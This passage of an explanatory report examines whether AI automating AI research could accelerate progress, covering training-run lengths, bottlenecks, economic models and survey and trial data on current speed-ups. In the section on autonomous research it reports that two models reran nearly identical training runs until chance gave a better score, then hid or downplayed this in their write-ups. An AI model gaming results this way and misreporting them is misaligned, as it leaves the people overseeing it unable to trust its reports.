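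A long training run, then, mainly delays the feedback, because the AI doing the research gets no smarter until the new model is ready. So slow training is a better argument against self-sustaining acceleration than against research at a high but steady speed. An evaluator who judged the pace of research by how often a company finished a new model could miss even a large speed-up.

### How long are the runs?

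Chan and colleagues estimate that current training runs take three months or more. Epoch AI studied 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out, and found that training time had grown by about 40% a year, which means it doubles roughly every two years.

Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer, because a developer who starts a long run commits to the chips and algorithms available then, while a rival who starts later can use better ones. *The Longest Training Run* models this tradeoff for a run that must end on a fixed date. Starting L years before that date gives the run more time but multiplies the value of each day by e^(−gL), where g is the yearly growth rate of whatever the developer could have waited for, such as better chips and algorithms. The total, L · e^(−gL), is largest when L = 1/g.

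With algorithms improving threefold a year and the computing power a dollar buys growing 1.35-fold, g is about 1.4 and the longest training run worth doing takes 8.6 months. If Epoch's trend continues, training runs for the largest models would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029.

The same formula suggests that companies would shorten their runs if research sped up. The limit would fall to 4.8 months if software progress became twice as fast, and to about one month if it became ten times as fast. A company whose research sped up tenfold would therefore have good reason to move from the first row of the table above to the second. The formula assumes that developers can't switch to better algorithms mid-run. If they can, they have less reason to shorten the run, but they also wait less for the benefits of those algorithms.

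### Does retraining stop the feedback?

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note its author calls rough, is the most detailed treatment of this question. It starts by estimating how many times software must double before the pace of progress doubles, assuming no retraining. Its best guess is five, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. The laboratory with r = 1.3 in the earlier example needs about 4.3 doublings.

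Retraining adds one more doubling. The company uses five doublings to build more capable AI researchers, who work twice as fast. It uses the sixth to train an equally capable model with half the compute, and so in half the time. Research and training now both take half as long, but this requires about 20% more software progress than speeding up research alone. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough without retraining, the company needs two, so retraining matters most when the acceleration would otherwise be fastest.

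In this analysis, retraining never turns an acceleration into a slowdown, because a company whose software keeps doubling can always use some of the gains to shorten its training runs. This works only if shorter runs can still keep all the chips busy, and Forethought accepts that retraining could cause a much longer delay if they can't.

Forethought also ran a simple simulation in which a company has just spent 100 days training the first AI that can do all AI research, and its software is improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. In one version, all the compute goes to research and every improvement takes effect at once. In the other, half goes to research and half to further training. The table gives the number of months until capability becomes infinite in the model, which in reality means until some other limit takes over. The values of r are the equivalents in the Jones equation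 when λ is 1.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Matching r | No retraining | Retraining, first run 100 days | Retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 1.5 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 2 | 3 months | 10 months | — |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

The delay is long because new training at first adds little to the 100 days already completed. In the simulation's main example, the model's effective amount of training is only 1.6 times its starting level after 60 days, but 13 times after 200 days.

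The first analysis finds a 20% delay and the simulation a threefold one because they make different assumptions about what happens before full automation. The first assumes that companies shorten their training runs as research gradually speeds up. The simulation starts with research already ten times as fast and training still as slow as in 2025. Gradual automation makes the smaller delay more likely, but runs were getting longer in Epoch's data, so companies had not yet begun to adapt as the first analysis assumes.

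The simulation probably overstates the speed of progress by letting the company keep training one model, which is quicker than starting again from scratch, and understates it by leaving out improvements made after training. Forethought concludes that an intelligence explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months if training runs still take about three months when the explosion begins. It could be faster if runs take a month or less, or if improvements made after training are large.

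### Experiments that wait for each other

Training runs are the longest wait in AI research, but not the only one. Skeptics argue that research is limited by how many rounds of experiments fit into a week. *State of play of AI progress*, an essay from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, criticizes the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* on these grounds. In the scenario, AI progress accelerates from twice the normal pace to a hundred times, even after counting the time that experiments take. The essay calls this very unlikely because researchers learn much of what they know by examining data, building intuitions and taking risks on large runs, rather than by optimizing a clear score.

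A commenter defending the scenario replies to the essay that the largest speedups come from AI that beats people at all of AI research, including the messy parts. In the scenario, 200,000 copies of such a system each work at 40 times human speed. But faster thinking doesn't make an experiment finish sooner. The essay also predicted that AI would bring no obvious acceleration, which is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled.

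Suppose a project needs eight experiments in a row. Each takes four days to run and another three for people to plan and interpret, so the project lasts 56 days. If AI did the human part instantly, the project would still take 32 days, a speed-up of only 1.75. But if six of the eight ideas fail and a good researcher can tell after one day, also stopping those six early would cut the project to 14 days, a speed-up of 4.

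Testing ideas on small models and stopping runs early both save time, but both can mislead. Some ideas look poor early in a run and do well later. How much time AI researchers can save therefore depends on how well they predict a result from partial evidence.

Researchers can also start follow-up experiments before they know the result of the first. If an experiment has three likely outcomes, each calling for a different next experiment, a company can run all three follow-ups at the same time as the original. Finishing four steps in the time of one this way takes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 experiments instead of 4, so a fourfold gain in speed uses ten times the compute. Finishing five steps in the time of one uses about 24 times the compute. A company with plenty of chips can save some time this way, but a company with a fixed stock soon runs out of compute to do it.

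The growth of AI's labor and compute since 2012 is weak evidence of how long researchers had to wait for results. Other sciences are somewhat more relevant. They have kept benefiting from more researchers, which makes a cap on research speed near today's level less likely, but they grew slowly enough to develop better tools along the way. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues calculate that a fully automated AI workforce could grow that much in months or years.

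### Why a billion researchers can't finish today

The Jones equation has no term for time spent waiting. It makes progress proportional to R^λ, which implies that enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in any amount of time. If λ is 0.5 and software efficiency now doubles every six months, about 690 million times as many researchers would double it in ten minutes.

Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Trammell therefore adds an input called parallelization technology, meaning whatever lets researchers divide up work, do it at the same time and combine the results. An accurate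 simulator of the factory would be one example, and Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents is another. Progress then depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology.

Ho and Whitfill report a version of this idea in which a CES function with ρ below 0 combines the number of researchers with current software quality. As the number of researchers grows, progress approaches a ceiling that only better software can raise.

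This differs from the parallel-work penalty λ. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers always doubles the rate of progress, whether the company starts with a hundred or a hundred million. In Trammell's model, the rate of progress eventually reaches a ceiling, and extra researchers add nothing until the tools improve. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so past data can be enough to estimate λ without showing where the ceiling is.

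Whether the feedback continues depends on how fast the ceiling rises. In the laboratory with r = 1.3 and λ = 1, each doubling of the software multiplies the daily improvement by about 2.35. If the ceiling starts above the daily improvement and rises at least as fast, it never limits progress. If each doubling of the software multiplies the ceiling by between 2 and 2.35, progress still accelerates after hitting the ceiling, but more slowly. If the ceiling only doubles, the software then improves at a steady percentage rate. An r above 1 therefore no longer guarantees an explosion in this model, though an r below 1 still rules one out.

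Trammell still thinks that automated research will probably lead to an explosion. AI researchers can share code and results without years of training, so replacing people with AI could raise the ceiling a lot, though perhaps only once. But copies of a model tend to think alike, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. The ceiling also applies to the number of researchers, so smarter ones could get around part of it.

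Ord (2026) reaches a related result in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* by looking at what he calls the generation time, the time needed to go once around the feedback loop. Capability can become infinite by a fixed date, as it does in the Jones equation when r is above 1, only if the generation time shrinks rapidly toward zero. Ord expects any faster-than-exponential phase to end when developers can't shorten the loop further. But progress could still be fast with a minimum generation time. If the minimum were one month, and each generation of software were twice as good as the last, software would improve about 4,000-fold in a year.

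Nobody has measured how tight these limits are. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much slow processes hold AI research back, and want governments to consider requiring companies to report it. In a research note for METR (2026), two economists who worked on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly judge that the evidence for bottlenecks in data, compute or experiments is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Trammell proposes a test that companies could run now, in which increasingly large groups of AI agents get the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and the same amount of time. The results would show at what group size adding agents stops helping, and whether better coordination tools change that size.

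## How much do the tasks that still need people limit the speed-up?

Even if a company had all the chips it wanted and every experiment finished instantly, people would still have to do whatever AI couldn't. Under Amdahl's law, AI that does 80% of the work instantly makes research at most five times as fast.

Real AI systems take time too. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole project becomes this many times as fast:

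1 / (1 − p + p/s)

When AI does 80% of the work at ten times the old speed, the overall speed-up is 3.6 times. Making AI infinitely fast at the same tasks would raise it only to 5 times. Extending AI to 90% of the work, still at ten times the old speed, would raise it to 5.3 times. Once AI is fast, a company gains more from extending it to more tasks than from making it even faster.

By this formula, research can't double in speed until AI can take over at least half of the work.

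### When slow tasks fill the day

Suppose a ten-day project consists of eight days of coding and two days of deciding what to test. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, coding takes less than a day, and deciding what to test grows from 20% of the project to 71%. In 1967, the economist William Baumol described the same pattern in whole economies. Farming and manufacturing became so productive that they shrank as a share of the economy, while services that improved slowly took up more of it.

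This pattern could mislead an evaluator who relies on a staff survey. Researchers on this project would truthfully report that they spend most of their time on work AI can't do, even though the project is moving 3.6 times as fast as before.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones applied Baumol's idea to research, which they treat as a set of complementary tasks. If AI takes over some of the tasks and then stops advancing, research gets a one-time boost, but in the long run ideas grow no faster than before. If AI instead takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and steady growth can continue. Explosive growth requires AI to do every task, although automating only some of them could be enough if the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 1 rather than lower.

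Even full automation may leave a bottleneck, because an essential task can be hard to improve whether a person or a machine does it. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become roughly a hundred billion times faster at arithmetic since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that US businesses would have missed out on 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if they had automated no new tasks after 1950. This assumes that their machines and workers would still have improved at the historical rate. The estimate is preliminary and relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks businesses had automated and when. If it is roughly right, better machines raise productivity much less when they are confined to tasks that were already automated.

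Their forecasts also show how long a few remaining tasks, or "weak links", can hold back an acceleration. If automation continues as it has in the past, the US economy grows by only 2.5% a year in 2075. If the whole economy automates like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until about 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. These dates don't apply to AI research, which involves much less physical work than the wider economy.

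The tasks that still need people, or weak links, limit misuse less than they limit the speed-up of AI research. Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make the risks arrive sooner, because damaging one link can break the chain. Someone could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to attack the financial system even if that AI couldn't run a research program. A developer that fails to detect such abilities can't count on the research tasks that still need people to limit the harm.

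### Two limits on research effort

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) says three factors determine how much AI can speed up a field: the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, uses similar factors to build a test for self-sustaining acceleration.

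Tadepalli calls the share of research tasks that AI can do its capability, and the amount of research it does per unit of inference compute its efficiency. Let H be the share of tasks that only people can do, L the number of human researchers, and X the amount of AI labor, measured in researchers. The company assigns people and AI to tasks in whatever way produces the most research. Its research effort, R, then has two upper limits:

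R ≤ L + X

R ≤ L / H^(1/(1−σ))

The first limit is the company's total labor. The second is what the company could achieve with unlimited AI labor, if only the tasks that still need people held it back. The parameter σ measures how well extra work on some research tasks makes up for a shortage of work on others. At σ = 0, extra work can't make up for a shortage at all, and the second limit is the same as Amdahl's law with infinitely fast AI. Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61, taken from an Epoch AI model of the economy because nobody has estimated σ for AI research.

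The table shows research effort as a multiple of what the human staff could do alone, calculated from Tadepalli's formula. Each column after the second is for a different amount of AI labor, relative to the staff.

| Tasks AI can do | Limit at σ = 0 | σ = 0.61, AI labor 10× | σ = 0.61, AI labor 100× | σ = 0.61, AI labor 1,000× | σ = 0.61, unlimited AI labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
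| 80% | 5 | 9.9 | 33 | 52 | 62 |
| 95% | 20 | 11 | 91 | 515 | about 2,200 |

If half the tasks are automated, increasing AI labor from ten times the staff's labor to an unlimited amount raises research effort only from 4.3 to 5.9. If AI labor stays at ten times the staff's, automating 95% of tasks instead of 80% raises research effort only from 9.9 to 11. In the second case, AI labor is spread over so many tasks that people go back to helping with tasks AI can do.

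Neither limit does much to prevent a doubling. At σ = 0.61, AI that can do about a quarter of the tasks can double research effort, provided it supplies at least ten times as much labor as the staff. If λ, the exponent for parallel work, is 0.5, effort has to quadruple for progress to double, and AI must be able to do at least 42% of the tasks. The human bottleneck is therefore a better argument against a hundredfold speed-up than against a speed-up large enough to matter for a designation.

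### Why both must improve

Tadepalli puts this research effort into the Jones equation and holds the number of people and chips fixed. Suppose that 1% better software raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ%. Progress keeps accelerating if both of these ratios are above 1:

Efficiency returns = λ·η / β

Capability returns = λ·μ / ((1 − σ)·β)

As before, β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Efficiency returns are the number of times AI labor doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. They are a version of r based on the cost of running models instead of training them. Capability returns are the number of times the human limit in the second inequality doubles for the same doubling of effort.

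If AI efficiency improves fast enough but the range of tasks AI can do does not, the company gets an enormous supply of AI labor for the tasks AI can already do. The remaining tasks still depend on a fixed number of people, and they shrink too slowly to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The company moves to the right along a row of the table, where each step adds less to the speed-up than the one before.

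If capability is the only thing that improves fast enough, AI learns to do almost everything, but the company can't run enough of it. Teaching AI a new task doesn't add chips or let existing chips do more work, so the same amount of AI labor has to cover more tasks. Total labor then grows too slowly to keep up as ideas get harder to find.

In the long run, the lower of the two ratios determines whether progress accelerates and how sharply. In this model, people always keep some share of the tasks, so the outcome depends on how fast that share shrinks. Aghion and colleagues considered a constant yearly rate of automation, which gives steady growth. Here, faster software progress also speeds up automation, which can speed up software progress further.

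### What the numbers say

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns by dividing the logarithm of yearly growth in efficiency (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of yearly growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold). He calculates capability returns from the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. To allow for uncertainty, he draws 200,000 random combinations of inputs from ranges based on published estimates.

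| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | — | — | 49% |

Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. If that is right, the limited supply of AI labor from a fixed stock of chips would be a bigger obstacle to an acceleration than the work that only people can do, which probably would not stop it.

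The central estimate for efficiency returns is too close to 1 to show whether they are above or below it. Half the weight in the efficiency figure goes to an estimate of how quickly better algorithms cut the cost of reaching a fixed score on a science test, about 3.2-fold a year. The rest is split equally among three estimates based on training. One of these includes only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale, about 9% a year. Leaving it out and keeping the relative weights of the others would raise efficiency returns to 1.26. Counting experimental compute as a research input, which Tadepalli treats as the high end of the range for research growth, would lower them to 0.80.

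The 49% is the share of random draws in which both conditions held, not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. It depends on which ranges Tadepalli chose and how likely he made each value within them. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to a sustained acceleration, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest did. Someone who trusted the higher estimates of efficiency could therefore get a much larger figure from the same model. Tadepalli says the data are too noisy to support a precise probability.

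### From test tasks to research tasks

Nobody outside the AI companies can observe what share of research tasks AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each, but it published only totals. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Since 2023, the time horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days.

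To turn this into a share of research, Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. He infers how research hours are spread across short and long tasks from the human completion times in METR's test suite. These suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Finally, he credits software with 46% of the growth in horizons and larger training runs with the rest.

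Together, these figures imply that software progress alone automates about 69% of the remaining human-only work each year. Including the growth in training compute raises this to 92%. At that rate, if half of the research needed people in January, 4% of the research would still need them at the end of December.

That is a bold conclusion, because the 60% figure comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli had used all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling would have automated only 30% of the remaining work, and capability returns would have been about 1.4. If he had also set σ to 0, the bottom of his range, they would have fallen to 0.54.

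A more basic problem is the choice of tasks. METR built its suite to test AI, so the mix of short and long tasks reflects its designers' choices, not how AI researchers spend their time. The tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring. METR rated them on 16 features that make real work messy, and the average task had about three. A model might finish a well-defined ten-hour programming task but fail at a one-hour task like deciding which experiment a team should run next.

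The model may also understate what AI could do. If AI became better than the best people at choosing research directions, Tadepalli would count this only as greater efficiency at that task. Some forecasters expect such superhuman judgment to drive much of the acceleration.

### Where experiments fit in

In the simulation, learning the true value of Tadepalli's σ would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty over whether progress keeps accelerating. σ affects only capability returns, which are usually well above 1, so its exact value rarely changes the outcome. Because σ describes substitution between research tasks, this result doesn't answer skeptics who think a shortage of compute will stop the feedback. They are concerned with substitution between labor and experimental compute, which Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

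Tadepalli acknowledges that the model omits experimental compute. One way to add it would be to treat running experiments as a task that no amount of human or AI labor can do. If that task is essential and the number of chips is fixed, research effort has a ceiling even when people have almost nothing left to do. A company could therefore pass both of Tadepalli's tests and still be limited by compute.

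### Why gains may come in bursts

Tadepalli's conditions describe the long run. Over months, progress might jump and then stall, because a model soon uses up the improvements it is able to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. People are slower and can reach the whole tree. The share of apples left is:

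a · e^(−h−g) + (1 − a) · e^(−h)

Here a is the share of apples the robot can reach, and h and g are the efforts of people and robots, adjusted for how quickly each finds apples. Suppose the robot can reach 40% of the apples and works alone. It picks 25% of all the apples with the first unit of effort, 9% with the second and 3% with the third. Running more copies of the same AI also brings diminishing returns, because the copies look for the same easy improvements.

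After the burst, people go back to picking what is left at the same proportional rate as before, so the company's pace returns to normal, though it stays ahead of where it would have been. An evaluator who measured only the current pace would find no speed-up, even though the company's models had become more capable than its safeguards were designed to handle.

Cunningham and Shetty give some examples from early 2026. An AI agent run by the researcher Andrej Karpathy tried about 700 changes to a small training program over two days and found about 20 that helped, for a total gain of 11%. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, two changes contributed by AI saved about 1% each, while a training method invented by people saved 21%. Cunningham and Shetty estimate the value of what an agent could find at about a week of professional work in one part of their note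 and about a month in another. Newer models may find harder improvements.

The result of a test also depends on how optimized the code is at the start. An agent can make large gains on code that only people have worked on, but the same agent will find much less to improve if earlier agents have already worked on it. A company that tests each new model on its own heavily optimized code could therefore conclude that the model adds little, when earlier models have already made the easy improvements.

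Bursts can still add up to a self-sustaining acceleration if each one helps build a model that can find harder improvements. This requires enough undiscovered improvements just beyond the current model's ability. Each doubling of a model's time horizon must lead to improvements that more than double the next generation's horizon. This condition resembles Tadepalli's requirement for capability. Cunningham and Shetty have no equivalent of his requirement for efficiency because they assume that AI labor is plentiful.

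Progress can also stall because AI improves only some parts of training, the cause of the "growth spurts" that Cunningham and colleagues expect. In the earlier example of two equally costly training steps, where AI can improve only the second, overall efficiency A depends on the efficiency of each step:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

At first, making the second step 1% more efficient raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. Once the step is ten times as efficient, another 1% adds only 0.09%, and at a hundred times, 0.01%. The feedback loop depends on these overall gains, so it loses more than four-fifths of its strength by the tenfold point. An acceleration that sustains itself at first can end well before that point.

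These bursts may be hard to see from outside. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look fairly smooth, because companies release new models often and each human discovery gives AI more improvements to find.

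## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

AI can increase how much code engineers write, how fast they finish a given task, how much useful research they produce, and how fast a company's models improve. Companies mostly publish figures on code output and task speed, but the consequences of a missed designation depend on how fast the models improve.

An invented example shows how much these quantities can differ. An engineer used to spend half her time coding, and AI now makes that coding four times as fast. By Amdahl's law, she finishes her projects 1.6 times as fast. She also has AI agents build dashboards and do cleanup that she would never have done by hand. She now produces eight times as much code in total, but the extra work adds little to the research. If everyone at the company also works 1.6 times as fast, and compute has two-thirds of the weight, AI progress would be only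 1.17 times as fast at σ = 1 and 1.16 times as fast at σ = 0.71.

### Counting code

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code going into the company's codebase, up from a few percent before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

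The figure is more useful for showing when the change happened. Output per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, started rising in 2025 when models began to run code themselves, and rose faster in 2026 as the models worked alone for longer.

Some of the new code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to the job, so it didn't save four years of labor.

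### Asking staff

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with it as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, gives the same rough figure. Respondents volunteered for the poll, and Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat lower.

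METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked separately about speed and value. To measure value, it asked, for example, how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would need to replace them. The median reported gain in value was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question, while the median reported gain in speed was 3 times. METR had expected a gap like this because people use AI for many tasks that now take little effort but aren't very important.

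Even the lower figures may be too high. In an earlier METR trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

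The survey could also understate gains inside the leading companies, whose staff may have stronger models than the public does. METR recruited mainly through GitHub, academic directories and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded.

Controlled trials don't rely on people's impressions, but they are getting harder to run. METR (2026) reported in February that its new trial gave unreliable results, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to do some tasks without AI. If the people who benefit most stay away, the trial underestimates the speed-up. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time they spent on each task. METR still thought that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had in early 2025. If an AI developer waits for a reliable trial before making a designation, the evidence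 may get worse as research uplift grows.

### Measuring use

The share of OpenAI's research compute going to internal coding inference rose a hundredfold, but that could have been from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.3% to 30%.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor, up from less than one before June. The median researcher was using over $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000.

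These numbers measure how much AI labor OpenAI uses, not how much that labor achieves. Eight hours that an agent spends on a dead end still count as a workday. The number of experiments per researcher was also at its highest since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI's compute had grown significantly too, so the increase can't all be attributed to AI. OpenAI believes agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but expects overall progress to rise less than these measures.

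### From output to progress

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview estimates that the fourfold gain for staff found in the survey makes progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about fortyfold. This implies that compute matters even more than in the earlier calculation with two-thirds of the weight on compute, where doubling the pace took 8 to 25 times the labor.

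The table compares Anthropic's conversion with two simpler ones that set σ to 1. The last column assumes that the pace of progress is proportional to staff output raised to a constant power, which has to be 0.19 for a fortyfold gain in output to double the pace.

| Gain in output per researcher | Speed of progress, equal weights | Speed of progress, two-thirds on compute | Speed of progress, Anthropic's conversion |
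|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2× | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4× | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 8× | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, which implies that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it had been. If labor and compute matter equally, AI would have to make staff a little over three times as productive to produce that speedup. Under Anthropic's conversion, it would have to make them more than twenty times as productive. Models improved between the two estimates, but probably not enough to explain the difference, so either Anthropic gave labor too little weight or METR's central estimate is too high. METR's range starts at 1.1, which allows for the second possibility.

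A faster pace can also have other causes. Anthropic's capability scores rose between 1.9 and 4.3 times as fast as before in the period up to Mythos Preview, depending on where one places the change in trend. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research without significant help from AI. The public can't check this because Anthropic hasn't published the details of the advance, although it gave external reviewers more information. An evaluator therefore needs evidence of what caused a change of pace as well as how large it was.

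### Can AI do the research alone?

AI does best when someone else has chosen the goal and how to measure success. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the comparison with people is more informative than the 52-fold figure.

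In another project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability, while two researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed all their own experiments, worked a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

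AI has done much worse when asked to invent something new. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to develop a better training technique and compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. The technique from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for its slower training. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups hid or played this down.

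GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, had probably seen the human paper in training. It partly rebuilt the paper's method and got the best score of any model, but still fell short of the original, so a lack of ideas was not the only difficulty.

This comparison is demanding because Owen and Bye chose an invention already known to work. Many human research projects fail, and a typical team with the same chips might not have matched that invention either. The test also covers only one invention, so it can't show how often AI would succeed across AI research.

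Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a broader definition of success. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

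The agents proposed ideas similar to the human researchers' ideas, then rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, though Kirgis and colleagues think the work was too poor for this to have changed the outcome.

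Newer models still have some of these weaknesses. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

All these tests measure whether AI can do research without people. AI that fails every one of them could still more than double the speed of a project by doing 60% of the work ten times as fast. A developer that took these failures as proof that AI speeds up research only a little could easily miss a speedup of that size.

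AI may already help with some of the judgment as well. Anthropic asked various models what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude was about to go off course. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But in 127 cases where the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time, so a researcher taking advice from Mythos Preview would need to know when to ignore it.

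### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues used the available figures to check whether AI progress already meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

The calculation multiplies the returns to research, r, by how much a point on the index raises research effort and by how many points the index rises when algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from the relationship between scores and training compute that a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points. If r is 1, the acceleration sustains itself when those 0.065 points raise research effort by more than 1%, so a full point has to raise it by more than about 15%.

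The estimate of the actual gain compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes that AI gave no productivity gain at the start and a fourfold gain, the figure from Anthropic's survey, at the end. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, so each point raised productivity by about 9%. The total gain would have had to be around tenfold to reach the threshold.

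But the threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. The first four rows of the table use different estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the last two are illustrations.

| Assumption | r | Gain per index point needed |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency and research effort both triple each year | 1.0 | 15% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 2.1 | 7% |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 0.83 | 18% |
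| Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year, an estimate for small models | 0.37 | 42% |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year | 0.68 | 23% |
| Better algorithms raise capability half as much as extra compute does | 1.0 | 31% |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, Ho's central estimate for all of training, 9% is enough. Faster growth in research effort raises the threshold, because the same progress then implies lower returns. The rapid increase in coding inference could have this effect, but Cunningham and colleagues left coding inference out because they didn't know its share of spending. The last row matters if many algorithms give their full benefit only in larger training runs. The estimate of 0.065 points comes from the effect of extra compute, so in that case it would overstate the benefit of better algorithms to a company whose compute is fixed.

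The 9% is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It comes from treating a survey answer about people's work as a gain in all research effort, although much of that effort is compute. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, a fourfold gain for staff raises total effort 1.6-fold, or only 3% per point, which is below every threshold in the table.

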